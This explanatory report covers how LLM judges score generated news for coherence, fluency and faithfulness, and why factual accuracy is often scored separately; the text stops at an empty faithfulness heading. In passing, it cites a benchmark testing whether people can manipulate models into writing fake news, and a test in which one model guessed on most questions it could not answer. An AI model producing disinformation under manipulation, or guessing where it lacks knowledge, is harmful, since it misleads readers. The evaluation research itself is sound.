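# Scoring generated news with LLM judges: coherence, fluency and faithfulness, with factual accuracy assessed separately

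## What is being scored, and how agreement with people is measured

Generated news is journalistic text written by a language model, from two-sentence summaries to full reports. Human readers can rate it, but they are slow and expensive, and a single system may produce thousands of articles a day. Many evaluators therefore use a second language model, an LLM judge, which reads each text against written criteria and returns a score, usually from 1 to 5. The score is useful only if it agrees with the ratings careful human readers would give. Researchers measure this agreement with several statistics, and the same judge can do well on one and poorly on another.

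### Texts, sources and qualities

When a model summarises a published article, that article is the source. A report may instead be based on a reporter's notes, or on data such as match statistics, election returns or a company's quarterly figures, and those notes or data are then the source. When a model simplifies, shortens or recasts an article for another audience, the source is the original article. Researchers generate deliberately invented news to train and test detectors of false stories, and other people generate it to deceive or amuse. Its only source is the brief, the instruction that sets out the event or claim the story must present.

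Evaluators of such texts mostly ask about four qualities:

- Coherence is how well the sentences fit together into an ordered whole.
- Fluency is how well formed and readable the individual sentences are.
- Faithfulness is agreement with the source, whether or not the source is true.
- Factual accuracy is agreement with the world, whatever the source says.

A text can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reprints a machine summary of a football story. In the story, the pundit Paul Merson mocks the Tottenham player Andros Townsend for coming on with seven minutes left of a 0-0 draw. In the summary, Merson comes on instead, Townsend scores in the 89th minute, and the text closes with an invitation to click for Arsenal news. Most of the sentences read tolerably well,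 but they describe things that did not happen. Three experts all gave the summary 1 out of 5 for faithfulness, while their fluency scores were 4, 2 and 3.

A text can also be faithful to its source without being factually accurate. If an article gives the wrong death toll, a summary that repeats the figure is faithful but inaccurate, and silently correcting it reverses both judgements. Similarly, a story written from a false brief has to repeat the falsehoods to be faithful. Some rubrics therefore score factual accuracy separately. In *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a study of how to evaluate Russian-language models, a factual error in generated journalism does not lower the coherence score as long as the story stays logical.

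### A judge and its rubric

A rubric gives the judge written criteria, a scale and the meaning of each score. In the coherence rubric of Haldar and colleagues, a 5 means that the sentences flow naturally and build one body of information, a 3 means that the text has a visible structure but gaps or abrupt turns at one or two points, and a 1 means that it is a set of unrelated fragments. Their prompt opens with the task of rating one summary of a news article on one metric. It then gives the definition of coherence, the rubric, a few steps to follow, the article and the summary, and ends with a blank beside the word "Coherence" for the judge to fill in. They leave the article out when scoring fluency because fluency is a property of the summary alone. The layout follows G-Eval, the best-known form of the method, which Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced in *G-EVAL*.

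Before LLM judges, the standard tool was ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a generated text shares with a reference text written by a person. It needs a reference for every article and gives no credit for a good sentence that uses different words. On news summaries, Liu and colleagues found average correlations with human ratings of 0.16 to 0.21 for three versions of ROUGE, compared with 0.51 for a judge built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

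### SummEval, the common test set

Measuring such a correlation requires texts that people have already rated, and researchers usually take them from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020). It contains 1,600 summaries, one from each of 16 systems for each of 100 news articles. The articles were chosen at random from the test portion of CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news stories with human-written bullet-point summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Consistency is SummEval's term for faithfulness, and raters had to mark down anything the article did not support. Relevance means including the article's important content and leaving out the rest. None of the four criteria measures whether the article itself is true.

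The experts had all written about automatic summarization, two of them for academic conferences and one for an undergraduate thesis. The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Both groups had the same instructions and saw the summaries in sets of five, each of which included the CNN/DailyMail reference summary as a common point of comparison. In a second round, the experts reviewed scores that differed by more than two points and could see each other's scores. This caught obvious mistakes, but it also means that the final expert scores are not fully independent.

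One sample summary shows how differently the two groups worked. It is about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover in front of tourists. Its facts match the article, but the writing is repetitive. One sentence has the guard drop his rifle twice, and another says the incident was "caught on camera camera camera". These are the average scores.

| Criterion | Three experts | Five crowd workers |
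|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Consistency (faithfulness) | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Fluency | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Relevance | 4.3 | 3.2 |

The experts correctly penalized the repetitions under fluency and gave full marks for faithfulness. The crowd workers' scores all lie within half a point of one another, and Fabbri and colleagues interpret this as the workers mistaking the repetitions for factual problems. Most later work therefore uses the expert ratings as the human standard.

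SummEval's limits affect every result obtained on it. It contains only summaries, so it offers no direct evidence about reports written from data, rewritten articles or invented news. Its systems date from 2017 to 2019, and Haldar and colleagues point out that these systems make more surface errors than a current model would. Its human-written reference summaries are also weak. Experts gave them an average of 3.26 for coherence, against 4.16 for a baseline that copies the article's opening sentences, largely because the references were made by joining separate bullet points. Measures like ROUGE therefore reward summaries for resembling weak references.

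### Four statistics on five texts

Suppose people and two LLM judges have scored the same five news texts for coherence. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| Text | People | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| E | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Judge X ranks the texts in the same order as people do but scores each one two points lower. Judge Y gives three texts the same scores as people do and is off by one point on the other two, B and D, which it ranks in the wrong order.

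Spearman correlation, written ρ, looks only at order. It replaces each rater's scores by ranks, and tied texts share the average of the places they occupy, so the human ranks for A to E, counting up from the lowest, are 4.5, 4.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 1. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the gap between a text's two ranks and n is the number of texts. Judge X's ranks are the same as the human ranks, every d is 0, and ρ is 1. For Judge Y the ranks of B and D are each off by two places. The formula gives 0.60, but with ties it is only approximate; the exact method, an ordinary (Pearson) correlation computed on the ranks, gives 0.56.

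Kendall's tau also measures order, by taking texts two at a time. A pair is concordant if both raters prefer the same text and discordant if they prefer opposite ones. The usual version, tau-b, allows for ties:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)).

Here C and D count the concordant and discordant pairs, T₁ counts the pairs that only the first rater ties, and T₂ counts those that only the second rater ties. Five texts make ten pairs. Judge X agrees with people on eight, and both tie the remaining two, which are excluded, so tau-b is 1. Judge Y has five concordant pairs and one discordant pair (texts B and D). People alone tie two pairs and the judge alone ties two, so tau-b is (5 − 1)/√(8 × 8), or 0.5. Tau tends to be lower than Spearman's ρ on the same data, so one paper's tau is not comparable with another's ρ.

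Krippendorff's alpha asks about the scores themselves. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement that raters show on the same texts and Dₑ is the disagreement one would expect if chance had handed out the scores. In the interval version, disagreement means the squared difference between two scores. Judge X is always two points away from people, so Dₒ is 4. To get Dₑ, one pools all ten scores in the human and Judge X columns and averages the squared difference over every possible pair, which comes to 3.47. Alpha is 1 − 4/3.47, or −0.15. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 the level of chance; below 0 the raters disagree systematically, though in a small sample a slightly negative value can also be an accident. For Judge Y, Dₒ is only 0.4, Dₑ is 1.24, and alpha is 0.68.

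Weighted kappa, which is for two raters, also compares observed with expected disagreement, but it defines chance differently from alpha. Alpha draws scores from one common pool, whereas kappa pairs each human score at random with one of the judge's scores, so its expected disagreement reflects how harsh or lenient each rater is. Under the common quadratic weights, a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. With these weights, Judge X's expected disagreement rises to 5.12 and its kappa is 0.22, while Judge Y's kappa is 0.64. If a two-point miss counts only twice as much as a one-point miss, Judge X's kappa falls to exactly 0.

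| Statistic | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (interval) | −0.15 | 0.68 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.22 | 0.64 |

Which judge is better depends on the job. An editor can rely on Judge X to pick the best of several drafts, but not to decide which texts score 4 or more and should be published, since it would reject all five of these texts and people would pass four. Adding two points to each of Judge X's scores would make them match people's scores exactly, but no such adjustment would put Judge Y's texts in the right order. Real judges can resemble Judge X. Haldar and colleagues found two whose fluency scores had a positive rank correlation with the experts' scores but a negative alpha.

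An alpha is also hard to interpret unless researchers report how they measured the distance between scores. In Krippendorff's example, four observers rate twelve items, and alpha is 0.743 if any two different values count as equally far apart, 0.815 if only their order counts (the ordinal version), and 0.849 if the numerical gap counts (the interval version). Fabbri and colleagues used the interval version, and Haldar and colleagues used the ordinal one. Researchers also need to report how they combined the human scores. Some average the scores of the three SummEval experts, which allows 13 different values between 1 and 5, while others take the median, which allows only five.

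### Single texts and system averages

When many systems are scored on many articles, evaluators must also choose how to group the scores before computing a correlation. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) distinguish four groupings in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*. On SummEval, they work as follows.

- System level: average each system's scores over the 100 articles, for people and for the judge, and compute one correlation over the 16 pairs of averages.
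- Input level: for each article, correlate the two sets of scores over its 16 summaries, then average the 100 results.
- Item level: for each system, correlate the scores over its 100 summaries, then average the 16 results.
- Global level: put all 1,600 summaries into one correlation.

Papers use different names for the same level. Gao and colleagues call it "input level", Liu and colleagues call it "summary-level", and Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton (2025) call it "sample-level" in *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too*.

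Another invented case, with three systems and two articles, shows how far system averages can part from single texts.

| System | Article 1: people, judge | Article 2: people, judge | Average: people, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5, 3 | 4, 5 | 4.5, 4.0 |
| Q | 4, 4 | 2, 3 | 3.0, 3.5 |
| R | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2.5, 1.5 |

The judge wrongly ranks Q above P on the first article and Q above R on the second, so the Spearman correlation is 0.5 for each article. When scores are averaged across articles, people and the judge both rank the systems P, Q, R, and the system-level correlation is 1. Averaging cancels errors that affect different systems on different articles, but it would not remove a consistent bias in favour of one system's style.

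The same gap appears in real data. Across 30 sets of human ratings from six datasets, Gao and colleagues estimated that judges built on GPT-4 Turbo had an average correlation with people of 0.92 at system level and 0.35 at item level. ROUGE-2, which counts two-word sequences, also correlated better at system level. Fabbri and colleagues reported a Kendall's tau of 0.59 between ROUGE-2 and expert consistency scores at that level, while Liu and colleagues later reported 0.16 within articles. Some of that drop may come from other differences in set-up, since the earlier figure is based on 11 reference summaries per article.

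System-level figures look high but are also fragile, because 16 systems give only 16 data points. Gao and colleagues repeatedly split the articles or other inputs of each dataset in half, ranked 32 automatic measures on each half by their correlation with human scores, and checked how well the two rankings matched. The match averaged 0.49 with system-level Kendall's tau and 0.77 with global-level Pearson correlation.

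Ties are a weakness of comparisons within an article. Experts gave most SummEval summaries top or nearly top marks for consistency and fluency, and Gao and colleagues report tie ratios of 0.67 and 0.53 in those human scores, compared with 0.10 for coherence. If all 16 summaries of an article have the same human score, rank correlation is undefined for that article. The evaluator must then drop the article or count its correlation as zero, and this choice affects the published average.

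Someone choosing between two news-writing systems needs the system-level correlation, while someone who wants a judge to flag individual bad articles needs a text-level one. The usual text-level choice is the input-level correlation, but it measures how well the judge ranks different versions of the same story, which is a slightly different task. A newsroom that runs one system over many stories has only one version of each, so the item-level correlation comes closest to what it needs.

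## Deciding whether truth in the world belongs in the scores

Before writing any criteria, an evaluator has to decide what, if anything, each score compares the text with. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a form on which researchers record how they ran an experiment with human raters. It has separate options for judging a text in its own right, against the system's input, and against something outside the system, such as a knowledge base. A rater needs only the text to judge fluency and coherence. Faithfulness also requires the source, and factual accuracy requires evidence about the world. Designers of rubrics for LLM judges often keep factual accuracy out of the quality scores, and some do not score it at all.

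### One news item, four cases

Suppose a newspaper in the invented town of Tolbury reports that the town's bridge reopened on Tuesday after repairs costing £4 million. The day is right, but the reporter misread the council's accounts and the repairs cost £6 million. A language model then summarises the article, and its summary could include any of these sentences.

| Sentence in the summary | Faithful to the article? | True? |
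|---|---|---|
| The bridge reopened on Tuesday. | Yes | Yes |
| The repairs cost £4 million. | Yes | No |
| The repairs cost £6 million. | No | Yes |
| The repairs cost £9 million. | No | No |

All four sentences are equally fluent. A judge that has the article can detect that £6 million and £9 million both depart from it, but someone has to check the council's accounts to find out that one of those figures is right.

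A true statement can also be unfaithful if it adds to the article without contradicting it. This would happen if the summary mentioned that the bridge dates from 1931 and the article gave no date. Such additions are common in summaries, and researchers disagree about whether to penalise them.

### Additions that turn out to be true

Researchers use "hallucination" to mean content that the source does not support. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) divided it into two kinds. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material in the source, while extrinsic ones add material from elsewhere. One of their articles was about Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, who expected to face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One system described Khan as a former mayor of London, which is intrinsic because the article mentions both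 Khan and the office but does not say he had held it. Another system changed Goldsmith's first name to Nigel, which is extrinsic. A third gave the year of the election as 2016, which is also extrinsic but correct.

Maynez and colleagues collected five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four by summarization systems and one by the journalist who wrote the article. Three trained annotators marked every span that the article did not support. Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained at least one hallucination that all three annotators had marked, and most of these were extrinsic. The systems predate today's language models, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

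The result for the journalists is less dated. About 77% of their own sentences also contained information that the article did not support. In this dataset, the human summary is the introductory sentence that originally appeared above the article, and journalists often put facts there that they do not repeat below. A judge that applied strict faithfulness would therefore mark down about three quarters of these professionally written sentences, even though most of the unsupported information is presumably true.

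The annotators also checked whether the 1,869 machine summaries that contained a hallucination were true, looking for supporting evidence in the article, on Wikipedia and through Google. More than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Of the best system's summaries, 26.9% were faithful and another 7.8% were unfaithful but true. Maynez and colleagues nevertheless argue that a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is accurate, much as a good sports report draws on the writer's understanding of the game. They acknowledge that the field has no consensus on this.

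They did not check whether the faithful summaries were true, but counted them with the true ones. If a BBC article contained an error and a summary repeated it, their method would not have detected the error. Their figures have no category for the £4 million sentence from Tolbury.

A year later, *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) reported a much more favourable result for additions. The study used the same BBC dataset but a different summarization model, BART, and checked individual names, dates and numbers instead of whole summaries. One summary changed the article's "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article gave neither the title nor the first name, but both were correct and would help a reader who did not know him. These are the results for all 2,838 items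 in 800 summaries.

| Status of the name, date or number | Share |
|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 67.7% |
| Absent from the article but true | 15.5% |
| Absent from the article and false, or impossible to verify | 14.8% |
| Taken from the article but misrepresented | 1.9% |

About half of the additions were true. This differs from the earlier study's result partly because the two studies counted different units. The system that correctly added 2016 to the London election also invented a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin in the same sentence. Maynez and colleagues treat that summary as false, whereas a count of names and dates would record one true addition and one false one. The studies also used different models, so comparing them does not show how much of the improvement came from better models.

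The Juncker example shows a drawback of scoring faithfulness alone. Applied strictly, the criterion penalises a helpful and correct title in the same way as a made-up name. An evaluator who wants to allow the title needs some check on factual accuracy to know that it is correct.

### The reasons for exclusion

One reason to score factual accuracy separately is that a combined score does not show what went wrong. If a rubric has a single accuracy mark that averages faithfulness and factual accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5, the sentence with £4 million gets 5 for faithfulness and 1 for factual accuracy, while the sentence with £6 million gets 1 and 5. Both average 3, but the first requires the newspaper to correct its article, and the second requires the developer to find out why the model departed from its source. *JailNewsBench* (2026), which tests whether people can manipulate models into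 writing fake news, uses a judge with several separate harmfulness scores for the same reason, since a single score would not show in what way a story was harmful. This is a strong argument for giving factual accuracy its own score, but it does not justify leaving factual accuracy unscored.

The lack of evidence is a more serious obstacle. A judge that sees only the Tolbury article and its summary cannot consult the council's accounts. If it must still score whether the summary is true, it has to rely on what it learned in training or on how the text sounds. *TrustJudge* (2025), a study of inconsistency in LLM judges, includes a prompt of this type for scoring factuality from 1 to 5. The criteria include the correctness of the information and the accuracy of data and references. The prompt refers to a user's question and a response, but not to any document against which the judge could check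 the response.

Models that have to detect falsehood from the text alone can end up detecting some other feature, such as machine writing. For *Lost in Speech*, Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) collected news articles from Kazakhstan and had language models produce versions with false or distorted content. They then trained classifiers to recognise the altered versions without seeing the originals. People had written all the true articles and models had written all the false ones, so a classifier could succeed just by recognising machine writing. To test for this, the researchers had a model rewrite 290 true Russian articles without changing any facts.

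| Share of articles that the classifier flagged as altered | ReMBERT | mDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| True, written by people | 35% | 22% |
| True, rewritten by a model | 100% | 59% |
| False, written by a model | 99% | 89% |

ReMBERT could not separate true from false machine-written articles at all. The other classifier, mDeBERTa, could do so to some extent but still flagged more than half of the true rewrites. Both are small models trained for one task, and a large LLM judge may do better. The risk still matters for evaluating generated news, because every text is machine-written.

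News creates a further problem because much of it concerns events after the judge's training data ends. If the data ends while the Tolbury bridge is closed, a true report that it has reopened conflicts with what the judge learned. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ended in October 2023, on 240 false and 40 true claims about later events. The model played various simulated American adults and rated how believable each claim was on a scale from 1 to 7.

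The model rated true claims 4.03 on average and false ones 3.25, a gap of 0.77 before rounding. The researchers also asked it what knowledge it had for judging each claim. It rated false claims 1.27 points below true ones when it reported relevant general knowledge about them, but only 0.28 points below when it reported no reliable factual basis.

The model could also improve without being given the facts. In another condition, Guo and colleagues first described persuasion strategies common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, and reminded the model that persuasive language does not make a claim false. On claims it had no factual basis for judging, the gap grew from 0.28 to 1.66 points. A judge without evidence can therefore partly separate true claims from false ones, but it does so by assessing rhetoric, which would be little help with a wrong repair cost in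 a plainly written report. Describing the strategies can also do harm. When a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the descriptions without the reminder, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims did not fall.

The experiment does not measure how well a current judge scores factual accuracy, because GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model and believability to a simulated person is not the same as truth. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so differences in style may have contributed to the gap. If they did, the gap would be even smaller between true and false claims written in the same style.

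Newer models have more factual knowledge, but they may also guess when they lack an answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second for factual knowledge, behind Claude Fable 5.2. At its maximum effort setting, however, the model guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, instead of declining to answer. The testing firm's October figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was only 4%, so the choice of judge matters a great deal. Neither figure is an error rate for judging news, since the test requires models to recall facts rather than check a text. But a scale from 1 to 5 with no "cannot tell" option forces even a cautious model to guess.

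Some researchers also find LLM judges less reliable on factual tasks in general. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) presents GER-Eval, a framework for testing how models write and apply rubrics. In one part of the study, five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, scored texts from four datasets using the same criteria as the datasets' human raters. The approximate correlations with the human scores follow.

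| Dataset | Texts | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| USR | Dialogue | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Responses to instructions | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| SummEval | News summaries | About 0.5 |
| SumPubMed | Biomedical summaries | Below 0.3 |

Siro and colleagues conclude that the models capture human preferences for clarity and fluency but struggle with criteria related to factuality. The comparison supports this only weakly, because the datasets also differ in subject, length and human raters. The judges' coherence scores, which do not depend on facts, were also closer to the human scores in dialogue than in summaries. The factual criterion in SummEval is faithfulness, which people who want to exclude factual accuracy from the scores would still keep.

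GER-Eval also compared the scores that models gave with and without worked examples when they applied rubrics they had written themselves. For GPT-4o-mini, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.83 on SummEval but only 0.25 on the biomedical summaries in SumPubMed. Llama and Mixtral, however, were more consistent on the biomedical summaries than on the dialogues. The paper is a good reason to test a judge on specialised material before relying on it, but it does not isolate factual accuracy as the cause of the problems.

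### News that is false on purpose

The remaining argument for leaving factual accuracy out of the scores holds however well judges can check facts. Sometimes the task is to write something false, and a text that does this well should not lose marks for being false. Two datasets of altered news show how designers choose criteria for such tasks.

Sittar, Golob and Smiljanić (2025), in *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification*, wanted false articles about vaccination and Covid-19 as training material for systems that detect fake news. They used the model Llama 3.1 8B. It listed the main facts of a real article in a table, changed a fact in the table and then rewrote the article to match. From 699 articles they obtained 338 false ones, which they assessed on three measures:

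- Coherence is how closely each sentence is related to the next. A language model called BERT converts the sentences into numerical representations, and the measure compares those of neighbouring sentences.
- Dissimilarity is whether the altered facts really differ from the original ones.
- Correctness is whether the new article agrees with the altered facts.

None of these measures gives a text a higher score for being true. Correctness measures agreement with a list of false claims, which this report calls faithfulness to the brief.

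One of their failures shows why this is useful. The original article was a fact-check of a claim that marijuana kills the coronavirus, and it included a warning that the drug could harm developing brains. The model was supposed to replace this warning with the false claim that marijuana improves young people's thinking. It added the claim but left the warning in place. It also kept the fact-checker's closing verdict, "We rate this Pants on Fire!", which no longer made sense. The researchers had asked for the false claim, so the defect was that other parts of the article conflicted with it. A low score for factual accuracy would not have revealed this, because a successful version would also have scored low.

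Aristombayeva and colleagues included factual accuracy for only some of their altered articles. They used three types of alteration and changed part of the rubric to suit each one.

| Alteration | What the generating model had to do | Criteria particular to this type |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | State things that conflict with the original article | Factual accuracy, credibility |
| Fabrication | Insert plausible details that the original does not contain | Factual accuracy, credibility |
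| Context inconsistency | Distort the logic, causes or order of events but keep every number | Internal consistency, logical coherence |

The judges also scored all three types on fluency, coherence, relevance and how well the alteration matched the type and severity the researchers requested. Scoring factual accuracy makes sense for contradictions and fabrications, where a low score confirms that the article is as false as intended. The designers replaced this score for context inconsistencies because they define these articles as distorting the meaning without making an explicit factual error.

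The judges could score factual accuracy because they had the original article, so they were measuring faithfulness in the sense used here. The two are the same in this case only because the researchers treated articles from established outlets as true.

Two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat, scored the same sample of 216 articles. Their weighted kappa was 0.88 for factual accuracy and only 0.31 for fluency. The prompt told both judges which type of alteration to expect and how severe it was, so they may partly have scored that label instead of the text. This weakens the evidence that models can judge accuracy reliably when they have something to compare the text with. Claude's scores for factual accuracy and credibility were identical for all 144 articles that received both, so the credibility score added no information on this sample. One would expect the two scores to differ at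 least occasionally, because a mild fabrication is supposed to remain plausible.

Designers outside the study of fake news make similar choices. In *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025), a model receives a claim and a verdict on it, then writes an article explaining the verdict. The researchers worked with professional fact-checkers to design criteria for relevance, comprehensibility, importance and the presentation of evidence. An article gets full marks for relevance if it is consistent with the verdict the model received. In *Eye of Judgement*, the criterion for agreement with real-world facts does not apply to most fiction. For those texts, the coherence score covers whether the story is consistent with its own facts.

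### The case for keeping truth in

People read the news to find out what happened. Someone who needs to cross the river in Tolbury is not helped by a well-written article that gives the wrong day. Scores that cover only how well the article reads and how closely it follows its source leave out factual accuracy, which matters most to this reader.

Such an article can also do very well on the remaining scores. In the sample from *Lost in Speech*, mildly fabricated articles averaged between 4.0 and 4.4 for both coherence and fluency, depending on the language, but between 1.6 and 2.0 for factual accuracy.

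Scoring faithfulness would expose these articles, because the originals were available and presumably correct. It would not help when the source is wrong. The sentence giving the cost of the bridge repairs as £4 million deserves full marks for fluency and faithfulness, and it doesn't reduce coherence. The rubric for fact-checking articles has the same gap. If the verdict supplied to the model is wrong, a clear article that argues for it with well-presented evidence can score 5 on every criterion. This would serve readers of a fact-check especially badly.

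People may also misunderstand the score. If a developer reports that a system's articles average 4.6 out of 5 for quality, readers may reasonably assume that quality in news includes accuracy. The developer knows that the score excludes accuracy, but others may repeat it without saying so. Managers who use it to choose between two systems could then pick the one that writes more smoothly but makes more factual mistakes.

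The usual reply is that an evaluation can leave truth out of the coherence score and still assess it separately. *Eye of Judgement*, for example, has a separate criterion for real-world facts in journalism, which penalises a text that confuses the names of famous people or companies or gets important dates wrong. Someone who reads both scores can see that an article is well organised but factually wrong. They could not see this from a single combined score, or from a coherence score that fell whenever the judge noticed a factual error.

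This reply answers most of the objections, but only if someone does score factual accuracy and reports it as prominently as the other scores. It also changes who does the scoring. The arguments about missing evidence and old training data apply to a judge that has only the text and its source. They are much weaker when the judge can search the web or consult official records, or when a person checks the facts.

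### When exclusion is wrong

Leaving factual accuracy out of the scores is wrong when they are the only check before publication. If a newsroom automatically publishes every article that scores 4 or more, accuracy has to be part of that decision. A separate accuracy test that each article must pass would work better than averaging accuracy with fluency, because an average lets good writing make up for a serious error.

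A generated article that has no real source needs a factual check by someone with access to evidence, even if the evaluator is mainly interested in the writing. If someone asks a model for an article about the history of the Tolbury bridge and supplies nothing else, the model has to rely on what it learned in training. The judge can check that the article is about the bridge, but it has no document to check the dates, the engineers or the cost against. A faithfulness score will therefore detect almost no invented details, and fluency and coherence scores will detect none.

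In a third situation, the writer's job includes correcting the source. A model that turns press releases or eyewitness statements into news should not repeat whatever it receives. If it can see the council's accounts and uses them to correct £4 million to £6 million, it has done what a good reporter would do, but a strict faithfulness score would penalise it. The evaluator can partly fix this by counting the council's accounts as a second source. But when the model may look for its own evidence, no fixed set of sources is enough, and factual accuracy has to be one of the main scores.

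Even where the scores should exclude factual accuracy, they should still reflect contradictions within an article. An article in which the bridge reopens on Tuesday but is still closed on Wednesday, with no explanation, is incoherent whatever really happened. The same applies to invented news. The marijuana article was supposed to be false, but it still deserved a low mark for contradicting itself.

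## Writing the criteria for coherence, fluency and faithfulness

An evaluator who keeps factual accuracy out of the quality scores has to tell the judge how to do so. If the evaluator only asks for a coherence rating from 1 to 5, the judge has to decide whether a wrong repair cost in the Tolbury article counts. A usable criterion defines the quality, lists what does not count and describes the texts that deserve a 1, a 3 and a 5. The evaluator also has to decide what material to give the judge.

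| Criterion | What lowers the score | What does not | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Confusing order, jumps, unclear references, contradictions within the text | Clumsy sentences, false statements | The text |
| Fluency | Faulty grammar, garbled or unnatural wording | Order of the sentences, false statements | The text |
| Faithfulness | Statements that the source contradicts or does not support | Poor writing, errors taken from the source | The text and the whole source |

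### Coherence

SummEval defines a coherent summary as one that builds "from sentence to sentence to a coherent body of information". Its raters filled in a form with a looser criterion, which was whether the sentences fit together and sound natural. Sounding natural is closer to fluency, so a rater who followed the form could mark a summary down for one clumsy phrase under both coherence and fluency.

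A rubric for news has a different overlap. Lin and Tsai (2025), in *ScoreRAG*, describe a system that writes Chinese-language news articles using earlier reports from a database. They invited experts to design the scoring criteria. To get 5 for coherence, an article must cover who, what, when, where, why and how, with a clear timeline and smooth transitions. An article that lacks two of the six elements gets 3, and one that lacks four or five gets 1.

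This mixes completeness with coherence. A short report that the Tolbury bridge has reopened can be orderly without explaining why it closed. The rubric also has a separate score for informativeness, which rewards background, causes and key figures, so one omission can count twice. Coherence makes up 20% of the total score and informativeness 35%, so an omission that lowers both from 5 to 3 lowers the total by 1.1 points. By comparison, Lin and Tsai found a difference of only 0.30 points between their system and a model that wrote without the earlier reports.

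Missing details can still damage coherence. If a report contains "he then resigned" without mentioning any man before it, the reader cannot tell who resigned. A reasonable rule is to lower the coherence score for missing information only when the text makes no sense without it.

Some flaws fall under two criteria, however carefully the evaluator words the criteria. Another of SummEval's summaries of the Buckingham Palace story begins with David Meadwell, the tourist who filmed the incident, and continues "he lost his footing", but it was the guard who slipped. The unclear "he" is a fault of coherence because it confuses the reader, and also a fault of faithfulness because it makes the wrong man fall. The summary also says that the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave the summary 2.7 for coherence, 2.0 for faithfulness and 4.7 for fluency.

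The criteria need a separate clause on factual errors. *Eye of Judgement* presents the POLLUX benchmark, whose clause for journalism excuses factual errors if the story stays logical. Under this clause, the false repair cost of £4 million does not matter by itself, but it would if the article also said that the repairs had stayed within their £3 million budget, because a reader could see the contradiction without knowing the true cost.

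The clause on outside knowledge should exclude the judge's beliefs about particular people, dates, figures and events, but allow common-sense reasoning. For example, a judge has to know that traffic cannot use a closed bridge to notice a contradiction between a sentence reporting the closure and another describing cars crossing the bridge.

The evaluator should also allow for the way journalists order a story. Many reports open with the latest or most important fact and then go back in time. A judge that treats "clear timeline" as "chronological order" would give these reports lower scores.

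Haldar and colleagues showed their judge the source article when it scored coherence. The criterion does not require the source, and leaving it out prevents the judge from lowering coherence scores for mismatches with it. The judge may still recognise a false statement from what it learned in training, so the exclusion clause is still necessary.

### Fluency

SummEval defines fluency as the quality of individual sentences, which should have no formatting problems, capitalization errors or obvious grammatical errors. The experts do not seem to have applied this definition literally. Fabbri and colleagues include a summary that is entirely in lower case, has stray spaces before its full stops and runs two sentences together, yet its average expert fluency score is 5.0. An LLM judge that followed the written definition strictly would disagree with the experts.

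Scores are better based on how much the faults disturb a reader. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They altered models' internal activity to make the writing less recognisably machine-made, and needed a judge to check that the texts, which included continuations of news articles, still read well. In their prompt, a text that scores 5 reads naturally from start to finish, one that scores 3 is understandable but makes the reader slow down or re-read in places, and one that scores 1 is very hard to read. A few slips that a reader passes over without trouble should usually lower the score by one point.

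That last instruction matters for current models, which rarely write broken sentences. Most generated reports will deserve a 4 or 5, but a judge that subtracts a point for every small fault would spread their scores over the whole scale.

Anand and colleagues also tell the judge not to penalise false, implausible or unsupported claims. They explain, "A factually wrong sentence can still be fluent if it reads smoothly." The word "implausible" is useful because a judge often only suspects that a claim is wrong. Other clauses rule out penalties for informal language, dense technical prose, deliberate headings and texts that break off at a length limit.

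The prompt needs changes before it can be used alongside a separate coherence score. It defines fluent text as "grammatical, coherent, and natural to read" and lowers the score for disjointed flow between sentences. That was reasonable for a study with a single score for the form of the writing, but in a three-criterion rubric a badly ordered article would lose marks for both coherence and fluency. News also contains quotations, and a witness's ungrammatical speech is not a fault in the reporter's writing. An evaluator who wants to assess formal news style should score it separately, as Lin and Tsai do under professionalism.

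### Faithfulness

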